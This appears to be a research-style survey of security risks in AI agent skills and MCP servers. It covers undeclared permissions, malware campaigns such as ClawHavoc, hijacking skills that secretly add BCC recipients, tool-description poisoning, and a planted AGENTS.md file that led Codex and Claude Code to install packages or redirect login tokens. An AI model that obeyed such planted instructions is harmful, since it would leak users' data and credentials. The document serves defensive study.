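The Agent Skills specification defines allowed-tools as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", so the agent can use them without asking the user. The specification's example pre-approves file reading and any terminal command that starts with git or jq. The list has no term for reading credentials or environment variables. A skill's author can mention a need for network access in a separate compatibility field, but that field is free text, which software can't reliably check against a script.

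According to the specification, support for the field may vary. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that the specification doesn't define how an agent should enforce the list, and that agents differ in whether they act on it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and gave this field as one example.

In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the pre-approval lasts for the turn in which the skill is invoked and ends when the user sends another message. Tools that aren't listed can still be called, subject to the user's normal permission settings, so even an empty list doesn't restrict the skill. If the note formatter lists only file reading, Claude Code in Manual mode still asks before running the formatter's script. If it lists the whole terminal tool, the script can normally start without a prompt, as can any other terminal command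 in that turn.

When a developer downloads someone else's project, its skills can come with their own lists of pre-approvals. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that a project skill's list took effect only after the user accepted a dialog about trusting the folder. The October version says that the list takes effect whether or not the user has trusted the folder, even in non-interactive runs. Anthropic advises users to check these lists before running Claude Code in a repository.

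Claude Code lets both skill authors and users restrict tools. An author can list tools in a separate disallowed-tools field, which removes them until the user's next message, but a hostile author would leave the field out. Users can write deny rules that remove a whole tool or block only certain calls to it. Anthropic says the harness enforces these rules whatever the model outputs.

The name allowed-tools makes the field easy to misread. A skill about permissions on SkillsMP describes the field as a way to restrict a skill, and gives the example of a "safe-reader" limited to three tools for reading and searching files. In Claude Code, that safe-reader could still write files with the usual approval. One listing isn't enough to tell how common this mistake is, but an author who makes it will think a skill is confined when it isn't.

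Even enforcing a list of permissions would not ensure that the user has authorised each use of them. In a test described in *Scan Before You Install* (2026), an agent had permission to read its conversation history and to send Slack messages. An instruction planted in a GitHub issue re-entered the agent's context through that history and named a recipient for the retrieved information. Its permissions allowed the agent to send the message, but the user had not authorised that transfer.

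### How Pandey and colleagues profiled 6,309 skills

Pandey and colleagues measured all four quantities on the same set of skills, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, which they scanned between 28 July and 25 August 2026. Their method had four main steps:

1. A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in the skill and recorded the capabilities it found evidence for, along with any security problems. Simple automatic checks also looked for things like passwords stored in files and invisible characters.
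2. Software looked up the skill's dependencies and checked whether the author had fixed their versions.
3. An agent ran the skill in a sandbox, which recorded processes, tool calls and network activity. The researchers did this for all but three of the skills.
4. A second model, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, assessed the record of the run.

Each skill received two scores. The threat score concerns malicious intent, and a skill counts as suspicious at 0.50 and malicious at 0.70. The exposure score rates, from 0 to 10, how severe the consequences of using the skill could be. It depends on how far the skill's capabilities reach and on features that extend them, such as autonomy and memory.

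The researchers ran skills whether or not the first reading had raised suspicion, so their results can also cover skills that look harmless. Wu and colleagues tested only skills in which SkillScope had already found a candidate action.

### Capabilities in the files and in the sandbox

The reading found at least one elevated capability in 4,431 skills, or 70%. The table compares the main capabilities with what the sandbox recorded.

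| Capability | Skills with evidence of it in their files | Skills whose run showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% | 518 (8%) |
| Read files | 35% | No figure |
| Write files | 31% | 2,571 (41%) |
| Send data over the network | 31% | 286 (5%) |
| Read credentials | 13% | 344 (5%) |

Credential access and network access appeared together in 397 skills, and 628 skills had all three parts of the theft path described earlier. These figures count skills with an available path, not actual thefts. In three runs, the sandbox recorded attempts to send data out that the researchers classed as exfiltration.

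The gap for shell commands is partly expected, since a single session uses few of a skill's capabilities. Pandey and colleagues therefore treat the sandbox counts as lower limits. The file-writing count may not be a reliable lower limit, though, because more runs showed file writing than there were skills with evidence of it. Either the reading missed the capability in many skills, or the testing agent wrote files for reasons unrelated to the skill. It is hard to tell which, because most skills ran only once, with no comparison run without the skill. Every comparison run the researchers did make showed shell use and environment reads.

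It is also odd that 518 is the number of runs that showed shell use, the number that showed environment reads, and the number of skills that a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read in the first step. If these are the same skills, the 8% may reflect how the researchers tested that group, and would be weak evidence of how often skills use a shell.

The figures from reading the files have a different weakness. The researchers had people check the verdicts about malice but report no similar check of the capability labels. A model might label a skill as having shell access because its reference pages include example commands. The finding that half of skills can run shell commands is therefore one model's estimate, though plausible given how many skills include scripts.

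A skill's capabilities can also change without any edit by its author. Of the 2,871 skills that named a dependency, 2,830 (99%) had at least one that was not pinned to a version. In 75 skills, a dependency came from a host that a stranger might be able to take over.

### How many authors declare, and how accurately

Pandey and colleagues could read the header fields of 6,061 skills, of which only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools. They compared those lists with the capabilities found in the files, using five classes of capability that the tools field can express. They left out credentials and environment variables because every skill that used them would otherwise have looked under-declared.

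| Result of the comparison | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| List matches the files | 166 | 22% |
| Understates only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstates only | 147 | 19% |
| Understates one class and overstates another | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 lists (59%) understated something and 304 (39%) overstated something. Of the 6,061 skills, 2.7% had an accurate list.

Skill authors tended to leave out shell and network access but to list file reading that the skill didn't need. Some of the network omissions may come from unclear definitions. A shell command can open a network connection, so an author who lists the terminal tool might reasonably think that this covers the network too.

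ClawHub authors declared tools more often than skillsmp authors (17.7% against 9.9%), but 88% of their lists understated what the skill could do, compared with 31% on skillsmp. So about 340 of the 457 understated lists must have come from ClawHub. The overall understatement rate of 59% depends heavily on the mix of marketplaces in the sample, and understatement may not be the more common error on skillsmp.

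### Whether an omission is a false statement

One objection to these figures is that a pre-approval list is not meant to be an inventory of the tools a skill uses. An author may leave out the terminal tool so that the user sees a prompt before the script runs, and calling this careful choice "understatement" makes it sound like a fault. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 research skills, 63 of which declare no tools, and similarly notes that an empty field does not mean a skill needs none.

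The objection is right that nothing in the comparison shows skill authors meant to mislead anyone, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that an omission leaves the prompts in place. Overstated lists are arguably worse, because they remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. By that standard, the important figure is the 304 skills with overstated lists, though the paper gives it less attention than the 457.

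But the objection also implies that nobody can use the field to find out what a skill does. A reviewer who sees only file reading in the list can't tell whether the skill has no other capabilities or its author chose to keep the permission prompts for them. Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces or independent assessors could work out the list from the skill's files and attach it to the exact version they examined, but they haven't built or tested such a system.

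### Why older systems produced the opposite error

Studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa voice skills all found that developers mostly asked for more permissions than they needed. Android's enforcement exposed missing permissions but not unnecessary ones.

Testing a skill doesn't reveal whether its tool list has missing or extra entries. If the author forgets to list a tool, the worst result is an extra permission prompt, and in many sessions the author will already have approved that tool. If a later version of the skill adds an upload step, it will work just as well with the old list. Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to this lack of enforcement.

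Their explanation accounts for the survival of understated lists, but not for the whole pattern. The field is unenforced on both marketplaces, yet the rates of understatement were 88% and 31%. Differences in templates, in the kinds of skill each marketplace attracts, or in the habits of a few prolific publishers could all contribute. Skill authors also overstated file reading, the error familiar from Android. Lack of enforcement lets both errors persist, so something else must determine which one an author makes.

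### Benign skills with high exposure

The next table sets Pandey and colleagues' verdicts on intent against their exposure levels.

| Exposure level | Judged benign | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 749 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 872 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 1,030 |
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 3,658 |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 6,309 |

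The scanner flagged 338 skills (5.4%) as suspicious or malicious. Tools for attacking computer systems, which security testers also use, made up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat. Another 1,306 skills were benign but had high or critical exposure, and they made up four in five of the skills at those two exposure levels.

These skills rank high because ordinary work can require powerful access. Pandey and colleagues give a hypothetical skill that reads a local report, takes a service's access token from an environment variable and sends the report to that service. It needs a shell, a file, a credential and the network, and a skill written to steal data would need the same access. Exposure matters even when the author is honest, because someone might take over the author's account or plant an instruction that the agent follows while using the skill.

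The "high" level may sound more serious than it is, however. About half of the skills (3,128) scored zero, mostly because they contained only guidance or reference material. The median score among the rest was 7.1, and the high level starts at about 7, so slightly more than half of them were high or critical. A skill can also reach the critical level because its access is broad, even if it has no critical problem. The reading produced only two findings of critical severity on this scale, but 749 skills were at the critical level.

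The exposure score doesn't follow directly from the list of capabilities either. At least 1,250 skills had an elevated capability and still scored zero. Narrow capabilities could explain this, but the detailed scoring rules are proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether they do.

The reading also found 776 skills (12%) whose instructions or code extended the agent's authority beyond the task. That is close to SkillScope's 9.6%, though SkillScope confirmed its cases by running the skills under specific requests.

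### How far the results can be trusted

Pandey and colleagues chose skills by popularity band and excluded the most popular skills and those that nobody used. More popular skills tended to carry more risk. The share with at least medium exposure or a risk finding rose from 35.5% in skillsmp's lowest band to 42.6% in its highest, and from 62.4% to 69.6% on ClawHub. A different mix of bands would therefore have given different totals, so the totals can't be used as rates for either marketplace as a whole. The sample also included 266 skills from a single publisher.

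In a repeat scan of 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict. Most of the changes involved skills near a threshold, so the inconsistency matters more for judging a particular skill than for the finding that most skills are benign. The test covered only verdicts, so it doesn't show how stable the capability labels or exposure scores are.

Human reviewers also read 140 randomly chosen skills rated benign in full and found no missed threats. This result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.1%, so the full set of 5,971 benign-rated skills could contain up to around 125 missed threats, more than a third of the number the scanner flagged (338). The review of flagged skills was unfinished, so there is no estimate of how many were false alarms.

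Running the skills confirmed little of what reading them found. Both methods flagged only 11 of the 336 skills that either flagged as a threat, and 978 of the 3,339 that either flagged as a risk. Some disagreement is expected because the methods look for different things. In one group of skills, for example, a setup script could make lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but no other file mentioned the script and the agent never ran it.

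Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner. No outside party has evaluated the scanner, and the company has not released its prompts or the full results. Metano Labs sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits if people conclude that looking for malware is not enough. The most dependable results are counts that need little judgement, such as the share of skills that declare tools and the share with unpinned dependencies, because anyone could repeat them on a fresh sample. The capability and exposure figures still need to be independently replicated.

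### Descriptions and hints on MCP servers

An MCP server's list of tools limits what an agent can ask it to do. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that the list doesn't cover the files or network connections the server uses. There is also no shared system for controlling that access, as there is on Android. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that each server defines its own authorisation checks. Some servers have none, and many check once and reuse the result.

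Server authors can also attach four optional hints to a tool, about whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether it is safe to repeat and whether it deals with outside systems. Like allowed-tools, the hints are not enforced. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted them on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry. They found at least one hint on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher had supplied 45.0% of the tools, and without it the share with hints fell to 52.8%. They didn't run any tools, so their census can't show whether the hints were accurate. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of a random sample of 2,766 tools.

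*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the comparison that Pandey and colleagues made for skills. It compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools, from 2,214 servers written in Python, with the tools' code. In one example, a tool is described as only looking up the weather, but its code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

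The program gathered the code behind each tool and asked a language model two opposite questions: whether the description was consistent with the code, and whether it was inconsistent. If the answers contradicted each other, the model compared the reasons for each and made a final decision. Asking only the first question missed more than half of the real inconsistencies in a hand-checked sample, and asking only the second raised many false alarms.

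The program flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of the total, or 11.2% of the 17,030 tools that had a description and code to compare. It flagged at least one tool on 35% of the servers. The true number of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 tools that the program had passed and found that five were inconsistent. The same rate across all the tools it passed would add nearly 400 cases. Of 200 flagged tools they checked, only eight were false alarms.

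Undeclared side effects, like those of the weather tool, were the main problem in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 470. The most common fault, at 35.4%, was a description of something the code didn't do. Unlike a request for an unnecessary permission, such a description gives the tool no extra access, but it shows that unenforced declarations can overstate what a tool does as well as understate it. A model chooses tools by their descriptions, so an author has a reason to promise more in them. An author gains little from adding a tool to allowed-tools, except that the user sees fewer prompts.

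## How malicious extensions reach users and what they do

Attackers deliberately write false descriptions of their extensions, because someone has to choose an extension before it can do harm. The extension can then cause harm in three ways. Its malicious code can run with whatever access the session gives it. Its instructions can misdirect the agent, which does the damage with its own tools. Or its text can persuade the user to install something else, in which case the extension's own files may do nothing harmful.

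In early 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc asked people to open a terminal and install the attacker's program themselves. Sandboxing the code that an agent starts doesn't help much against this, and neither does using a resistant model that may refuse harmful instructions.

### ClawHavoc

ClawHavoc took place on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw. Koi Security (2026), a company that sells software for controlling what employees install, audited all 2,857 skills listed there, judged 341 malicious, and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. One of its researchers did the audit with an OpenClaw bot and, according to the company, validated every finding himself.

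The attackers registered as ClawHub developers and uploaded skills in bulk, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. Intelligibberish's blog post *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026) dates the uploads to two waves, 28 skills from 27 to 29 January and 386 from 31 January to 2 February. The combined total of 414 is higher than Koi Security's, perhaps because the second wave includes copies on GitHub.

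The skills had names that people might search for. Koi Security lists 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 automatic updaters, many of which had the same name except for a random ending. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch anyone who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section had instructions to install another program before using the skill.

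On Windows, this was a password-protected archive containing a program that recorded keystrokes. The instructions supplied the password, which kept antivirus software from looking inside the archive. Mac users had to copy a script from a website into their terminal. The script fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, login keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

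Fake prerequisites are also common outside Koi Security's sample. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for skill scanners, includes 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) required a fake prerequisite. The paper attributes this to a few large campaigns, so the share may reflect which attackers were most active more than which method works best. It also notes that either the user or the agent might install the prerequisite. An agent with a terminal could therefore follow the instructions before the user had read them.

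The six skills outside the campaign were more varied. Two offered a working search of the prediction market Polymarket, but each search also ran a line of code, placed among hundreds of ordinary ones, that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. A weather skill read OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold keys to other services, and sent its contents to a web address. The other three asked for a fake authentication program. The Polymarket and weather skills contained the malicious code themselves, so a sandbox with strict network rules could have blocked it.

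The table follows these attacks through their stages.

| Stage | What the user sees | A control that could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | A familiar name, or one letter away from it | The marketplace verifies publishers and blocks lookalike names |
| Discovery | A plausible result for an ordinary search | The marketplace holds bulk uploads from new accounts for review |
| Installation | Professional documentation, sometimes with a prerequisite | The user or employer refuses programs from unknown publishers |
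| Activation | A setup step, or a tool that works as promised | A sandbox confines the skill's code; software on the computer blocks known malware |
| Access to data | Usually nothing | Network rules block unknown addresses, and the user keeps keys out of the session |
| Removal | The listing disappears | The marketplace warns everyone who installed the skill |

The early controls look stronger against ClawHavoc than the later ones. A marketplace can easily notice hundreds of near-identical listings, but a user sees only one of them. Once the user has run the fake prerequisite, the stealer is an ordinary program on their computer, outside the agent and its sandbox. Removing the listing or deleting the skill would not remove the stealer, and the user would still need to change any passwords it had taken.

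Koi Security gave ClawHub the full list for removal. According to Intelligibberish, the marketplace responded by adding a button for reporting skills. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi Security had counted 824 malicious ones. *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes further skills that evaded automated scanners. Some were designed to steal data and others to commit financial fraud through the agent.

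All these figures count listings. A listing may have had no users, and someone who installed the skill may have ignored the prerequisite. Koi Security gives no number for installations, infected computers or stolen funds. Its report does establish that attackers made a large, organised attempt, using software capable of serious theft.

### Why Koi Security counted 341 and SlowMist 472

A few days later, the blockchain security company SlowMist published a higher count. Its monitoring system, MistEye, had flagged 472 high-risk skills, according to BitDegree's *ClawHub Flooded with Malicious Plugins, SlowMist Issues Warning*. SlowMist traced most of them to one domain and one IP address, which it took as a sign of a coordinated group.

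The company's notice, which ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog* (2026) relayed on 9 February, came after Koi Security's audit. ClawHub was growing quickly, so even the same method would probably have found more skills by then. Koi Security's own count more than doubled by the middle of the month.

The methods also differed. Koi Security checked every listing on ClawHub at one point in time and reported the ones it judged malicious. SlowMist reported what its monitoring had flagged as high-risk. Crypto News Navigator describes the skills it reviewed as potentially compromised and warns that the number could still change. "High-risk" is a looser category than "malicious", though many of SlowMist's cases may well have been malicious too.

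Adding the two figures would probably count many skills twice, because SlowMist's work built on the earlier audit and both companies describe fake tools for following trends on X. The rise from 341 to 472 doesn't show that 131 new malicious skills appeared in between, and neither figure is a count of victims.

### How Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills

A more careful way to identify malicious skills is to run them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, the two catalogues covered by the earlier survey of skills in the wild.

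The researchers first searched every skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads access keys or text that tells the agent to ignore its other instructions. They also used a language model to check the instructions, because attackers can phrase malicious ones in many ways. The search flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious, 4.4% of the total.

The researchers ran each of these 4,287 skills in an isolated container with fake credentials. They tried each skill several times with different inputs, for up to 60 seconds, and recorded its network connections and changes to files. 762 of the skills did something that warranted a closer look. Two researchers then reviewed those separately and confirmed 157 as malicious, counting a skill only if both judged it at least probably malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate security tools, such as programs for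 testing a company's defences.

"Confirmed" here means that a skill misbehaved in a laboratory, apparently by design, whether or not anyone had installed it. The total is a minimum because a skill could wait longer than a minute before acting, and because the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns.

### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues describe two main types of malicious skill. Data thieves download and run code from elsewhere, usually to collect credentials. Agent hijackers override the agent's instructions so that it works against its user. Of the 157 skills, 110 were only data thieves, 16 were only hijackers, 8 were both and 23 were neither.

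One hijacker, a skill for sending email, told the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking the user or mentioning it afterwards. The user would see her message go out as expected. An approval screen that listed every recipient, including hidden ones, would give her a chance to catch it, and a rule in the mail connector could block unknown addresses regardless of what instructions the agent had read. Another skill, for Slack, barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

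The two types seem to overlap more than their names imply. The researchers say that hijackers want control and not data, but the email skill stole private messages without running any code of its own. The types are better understood as different methods, which call for different defences. Monitoring for strange programs would miss the email skill, and a filter for manipulative language could miss a skill that uses ordinary, polite wording to get the agent to run a harmful script.

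One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each impersonated a different brand, across 15 industries, but all 85 contained the same 26 lines of text. Those lines included a promise that the user's credentials would never be transmitted, while the skill installed a script from the attacker's server. A marketplace could have found the whole set by comparing new listings with one another.

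This publisher also accounts for most of the imbalance between the two types. At least 83 of its skills ran remote code, and at most eight of those also overrode the agent's instructions. Without the publisher's skills, 25 to 35 data thieves and 14 to 16 hijackers would remain, a ratio of roughly two to one instead of seven to one.

Other attackers copied existing skills more closely. One copied a 484-line skill for making presentations and added three lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files. A user who tried the copy would still get her presentation. Comparing the copy with the original would expose the change immediately, but only if someone knew which skill was the original.

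Liu and colleagues found 632 malicious features in the 157 skills, 532 of them (84.2%) in SKILL.md files. Only 209 of the 632 were attempts to manipulate the agent or extract data through its instructions, so at least 323 of the features in SKILL.md were something else, such as a command to download a script. Liu and colleagues argue that scanners built for code will miss most of the problem, but a code scanner that also read the commands in SKILL.md could catch many of those 323 features.

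Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the marketplaces. By the time they submitted the paper, 147 were gone, and the marketplaces later removed or delisted the other ten. They treat this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, but it is fairly weak confirmation, because a marketplace has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported with evidence. Delisting also has limited effect, because a skill's files can stay online in a public repository after it disappears from search results, and installed copies keep working.

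### Poisoned tool descriptions

Attackers can also hide instructions in the tool descriptions of MCP servers, because the model reads a tool's description before deciding whether to use the tool. The security company Invariant Labs named this "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) and said that products from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, were susceptible. Downes (2025), in a piece also titled *MCP Security Notification*, summarises the company's demonstration, in which a local MCP server led an agent to extract the user's private keys and send them to an attacker's email address.

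The user may see only a tool's name and a short summary, while the model receives the full description. The attack can also work through a tool that nobody uses, since its description is already in the context. A harness could reduce the risk by showing the full description when the user approves a server. It could also require separate approval before the agent opens key files or sends data out, which would help even if the user never read the description.

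Invariant Labs' test showed that the attack was possible in the products of early 2025, but models have changed since then. A January 2026 paper reported that the highest success rate across 12 agents was 84.2%, according to SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning*. Attacks succeeded far less often in the more recent Trajectory Labs test, but those attacks were placed in fetched material rather than in tool descriptions. A model may give more weight to a tool description because the harness supplies it.

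There is one account of attackers using the method outside a laboratory. Lil Business' *Your AI Coding Assistant Has a Back Door* describes npm packages with names such as "claud-code" that added a rogue MCP server to the user's agent. The descriptions of the server's three tools contained instructions for the agent to collect login keys, cloud credentials and passwords. The account is a secondhand report on a small blog, and it does not establish how many people installed the packages or whether anyone lost data.

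### A planted file that adds an MCP server

An October 2026 case gives newer evidence of how agents treat text from a source they trust. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following instructions in AGENTS.md, a file in the customer's Downloads folder.

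Developers use AGENTS.md files to give coding agents standing instructions for a project, and Codex reads the file when it starts in a trusted folder. Nobody knew how this file had got into Downloads. Forever Security suspects a website put it there, because a web page can save a file to that folder without the user clicking anything. Operating systems prompt the user before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

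The researchers ran the file in an isolated virtual machine. Whatever task they gave Codex, it first added an MCP server called "project tools" to its settings and then installed the package, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. The settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would load the attacker's server, even in an unrelated project. Deleting the text file would not remove the server.

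The attack worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) adds that most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package only once. The file contained 13 KB of mundane engineering guidelines. Its length seems to have helped, since the agent would have refused a short request to install a package.

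Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. The file presented a settings change as a way to connect to a company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's requests, including the user's login token, to the researchers' own server. Claude Code made the change about half the time. With a captured token, the researchers could use the victim's account without running any code on her computer. One of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious similarly redirected the agent's requests to a server that substituted another model.

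These success rates are far higher than those in the Trajectory Labs test, although the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The results suggest that a model's resistance to text on a web page is a poor guide to its resistance to the same text in a project's instruction file. The rates apply only when someone starts an agent in a folder that contains the file, but about half of Forever Security's customers start agents in their Downloads folder at least sometimes.

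The case includes no proven loss. Forever Security found the file on one customer's machine, and software the company sells blocked the installation before any code ran. The company showed that a website could deliver such a file, but not that one did so in this case.

Marketplace review would not have helped in this case, because the user never chose an extension. A harness could stop the attack by requiring the user's approval before an agent changes its own settings. Claude Code normally does ask for this, but the approval works only if the user recognises the change as suspicious. Forever Security advises users to avoid starting agents in the Downloads folder and to check new repositories for unexpected instruction files, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Users should also check the agent's settings for servers they don't recognise, and replace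 their login tokens if they find signs of an attack.

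## Extensions that change after they are reviewed

An agent may later load different files from the ones a reviewer read. The review is good evidence about a later session only if everything the agent loads is identical to what the reviewer read, including the extension's files, the packages it depends on, and any web page or server it consults. When something changes after a system checks it but before the system uses it, programmers call the fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

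An extension can change in four ways after review. Its publisher can release a new version, or someone else can take over the repository that holds its files. The extension can also fetch instructions or code from a web address while it runs, or one of its dependencies can change if the installer accepts whatever version is current. Users may not notice these changes, because the extension keeps its name and sometimes its version number.

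### New versions from the same publisher

In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an npm package called postmark-mcp had begun copying its users' email to an outside address. The package was an MCP server that let an agent send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service that had no part in making it. For 15 versions it worked as described. Version 1.0.16 then added a line that put the address in the BCC field of every message. A reviewer would have been right to approve an earlier version. Anyone whose settings fetched the latest release received the new line automatically, and their mail still arrived normally.

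Attackers used the same delay in a larger campaign on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for agents, presented its findings on the campaign at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers copied real skills, published the copies under similar names and left them harmless while installs accumulated. Later they added instructions for the agent to collect login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens and send them to the attackers' servers.

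One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that this is a count of total installs, not users, and that Zenity could not say how many people the attack affected. The number of victims is probably far smaller, because one person can install a skill many times, and someone who installed a clean copy and never updated it would not have received the harmful instructions.

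Orca Security tested a prominent skill marketplace, which it doesn't name, and found that anyone could raise a skill's install count by sending simple web requests. The marketplace scanned each skill when it was first listed and again only when it became popular. Orca's researchers published a harmless skill, waited for it to pass the scan, and then changed it. The listing still showed the clean result while new users installed the changed version.

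That marketplace's update command also refreshed all of a user's installed skills at once, with no way to see the changes first or keep one skill at its current version. A skill could change without any action by its publisher, because installing another skill with the same name silently replaced it.

Within 12 hours, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills that Zenity had reported, but users had to delete installed copies themselves. Deleting a skill's folder may not always be enough, because one of the skills contained an instruction for the agent to rewrite its standing prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if it was deleted.

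### Takeover of a repository

Control of an extension can pass to someone else while its address stays the same. CraftedSignal (2026) describes one way this can happen on GitHub. When developers rename their accounts, their old usernames become available to anyone. An attacker can register an old username and recreate the repository under it, so that all future downloads of the skill come from the attacker's repository. A study found 121 skills that relied on seven repositories vulnerable to this kind of takeover. The most popular of those skills had over 2,000 downloads.

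Those figures are for skills that someone could have taken over. AIR, a security company also known as Air Security, claims to have found actual takeovers, which it calls SkillJacking. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that AIR found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, reaching 134,000 agents.

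Both figures come from AIR. Help Net Security's account doesn't say who hijacked the skills, how AIR counted the agents, or whether the new owners added anything harmful. The 134,000 is therefore better read as a count of agents exposed to a change of owner than as a count of compromised ones. Users can't easily judge this kind of exposure, because the old maintainer's good reputation stays attached to the address.

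### Instructions fetched at run time

AIR also ran an experiment, published in June 2026, with a skill whose own files never needed to change. Its researchers wrote the skill, called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they submitted it to a collection of 156 skills with around 36,000 GitHub stars. The collection accepted it after a few days, so the new skill appeared to share those stars. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

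The skill directed the agent to install Stitch's software by following documentation at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count the agents it had reached.

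Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's account against the traces on GitHub, including the request to add the skill, its review and the file itself. He found no malicious line in the file. Its instructions were to treat the outside documentation as authoritative, install anything missing and spare the user the setup details. Hoppe notes that an honest author might write the same guide for new software. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know where Google's tool is really hosted.

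The file was still public when Hoppe wrote on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. Help Net Security reports that AIR's plugin was removed, but it may be referring to a different listing.

Hoppe's check is good evidence for AIR's method but not for its claim to have reached roughly 26,000 agents. The Hacker News cautions that nobody has independently confirmed that number, and that AIR was launching its own managed marketplace when it published the results. The weakness exists regardless of the number, because a reviewer could compare every file in the skill with the approved copy, find them identical, and still miss the change.

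Remote MCP servers have this weakness by design. Red Hat (2026) points out that an operator can change what a server returns without making a commit or passing a review. A plugin that pins the server's address still relies on whatever the operator sends from it. For example, the operator could change a tool description, which would enter the model's context without altering any file on the user's computer.

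### Dependencies that change under a fixed release

Pandey and colleagues found that most skills that name dependencies leave at least one unpinned. Pinning the extension itself doesn't necessarily pin its dependencies. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a case from the lab of Corelight, a network security company. James Lagermann, a director there, found that an MCP server pinned to one release had run with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

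The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. The server's project had a lockfile, but the launcher ignored it and fetched the latest acceptable versions of the server's dependencies each time it rebuilt the environment. Most launches reused a saved environment, but the launcher had still built 19 environments for the same release and commit, about one every two days.

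The servers on this workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, so malicious code in any dependency could have had wide access. Help Net Security doesn't report that any of the 23 changed packages was malicious. But a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm did hit MCP-themed Python packages in June 2026, and it targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

Lagermann's team also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation method would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. A user who followed the official instructions for one of these 23 could reasonably believe that its version was fixed. The sample is small and partly Corelight's own, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

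### Plugin4Shell

A commit pin should stop new versions and repository takeovers from reaching a user unnoticed. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records its commit hash in the catalogue, and every agent then requests the files with that hash. Any change to the files changes the hash, but the pin only protects the user if someone checks that the files that arrive match it.

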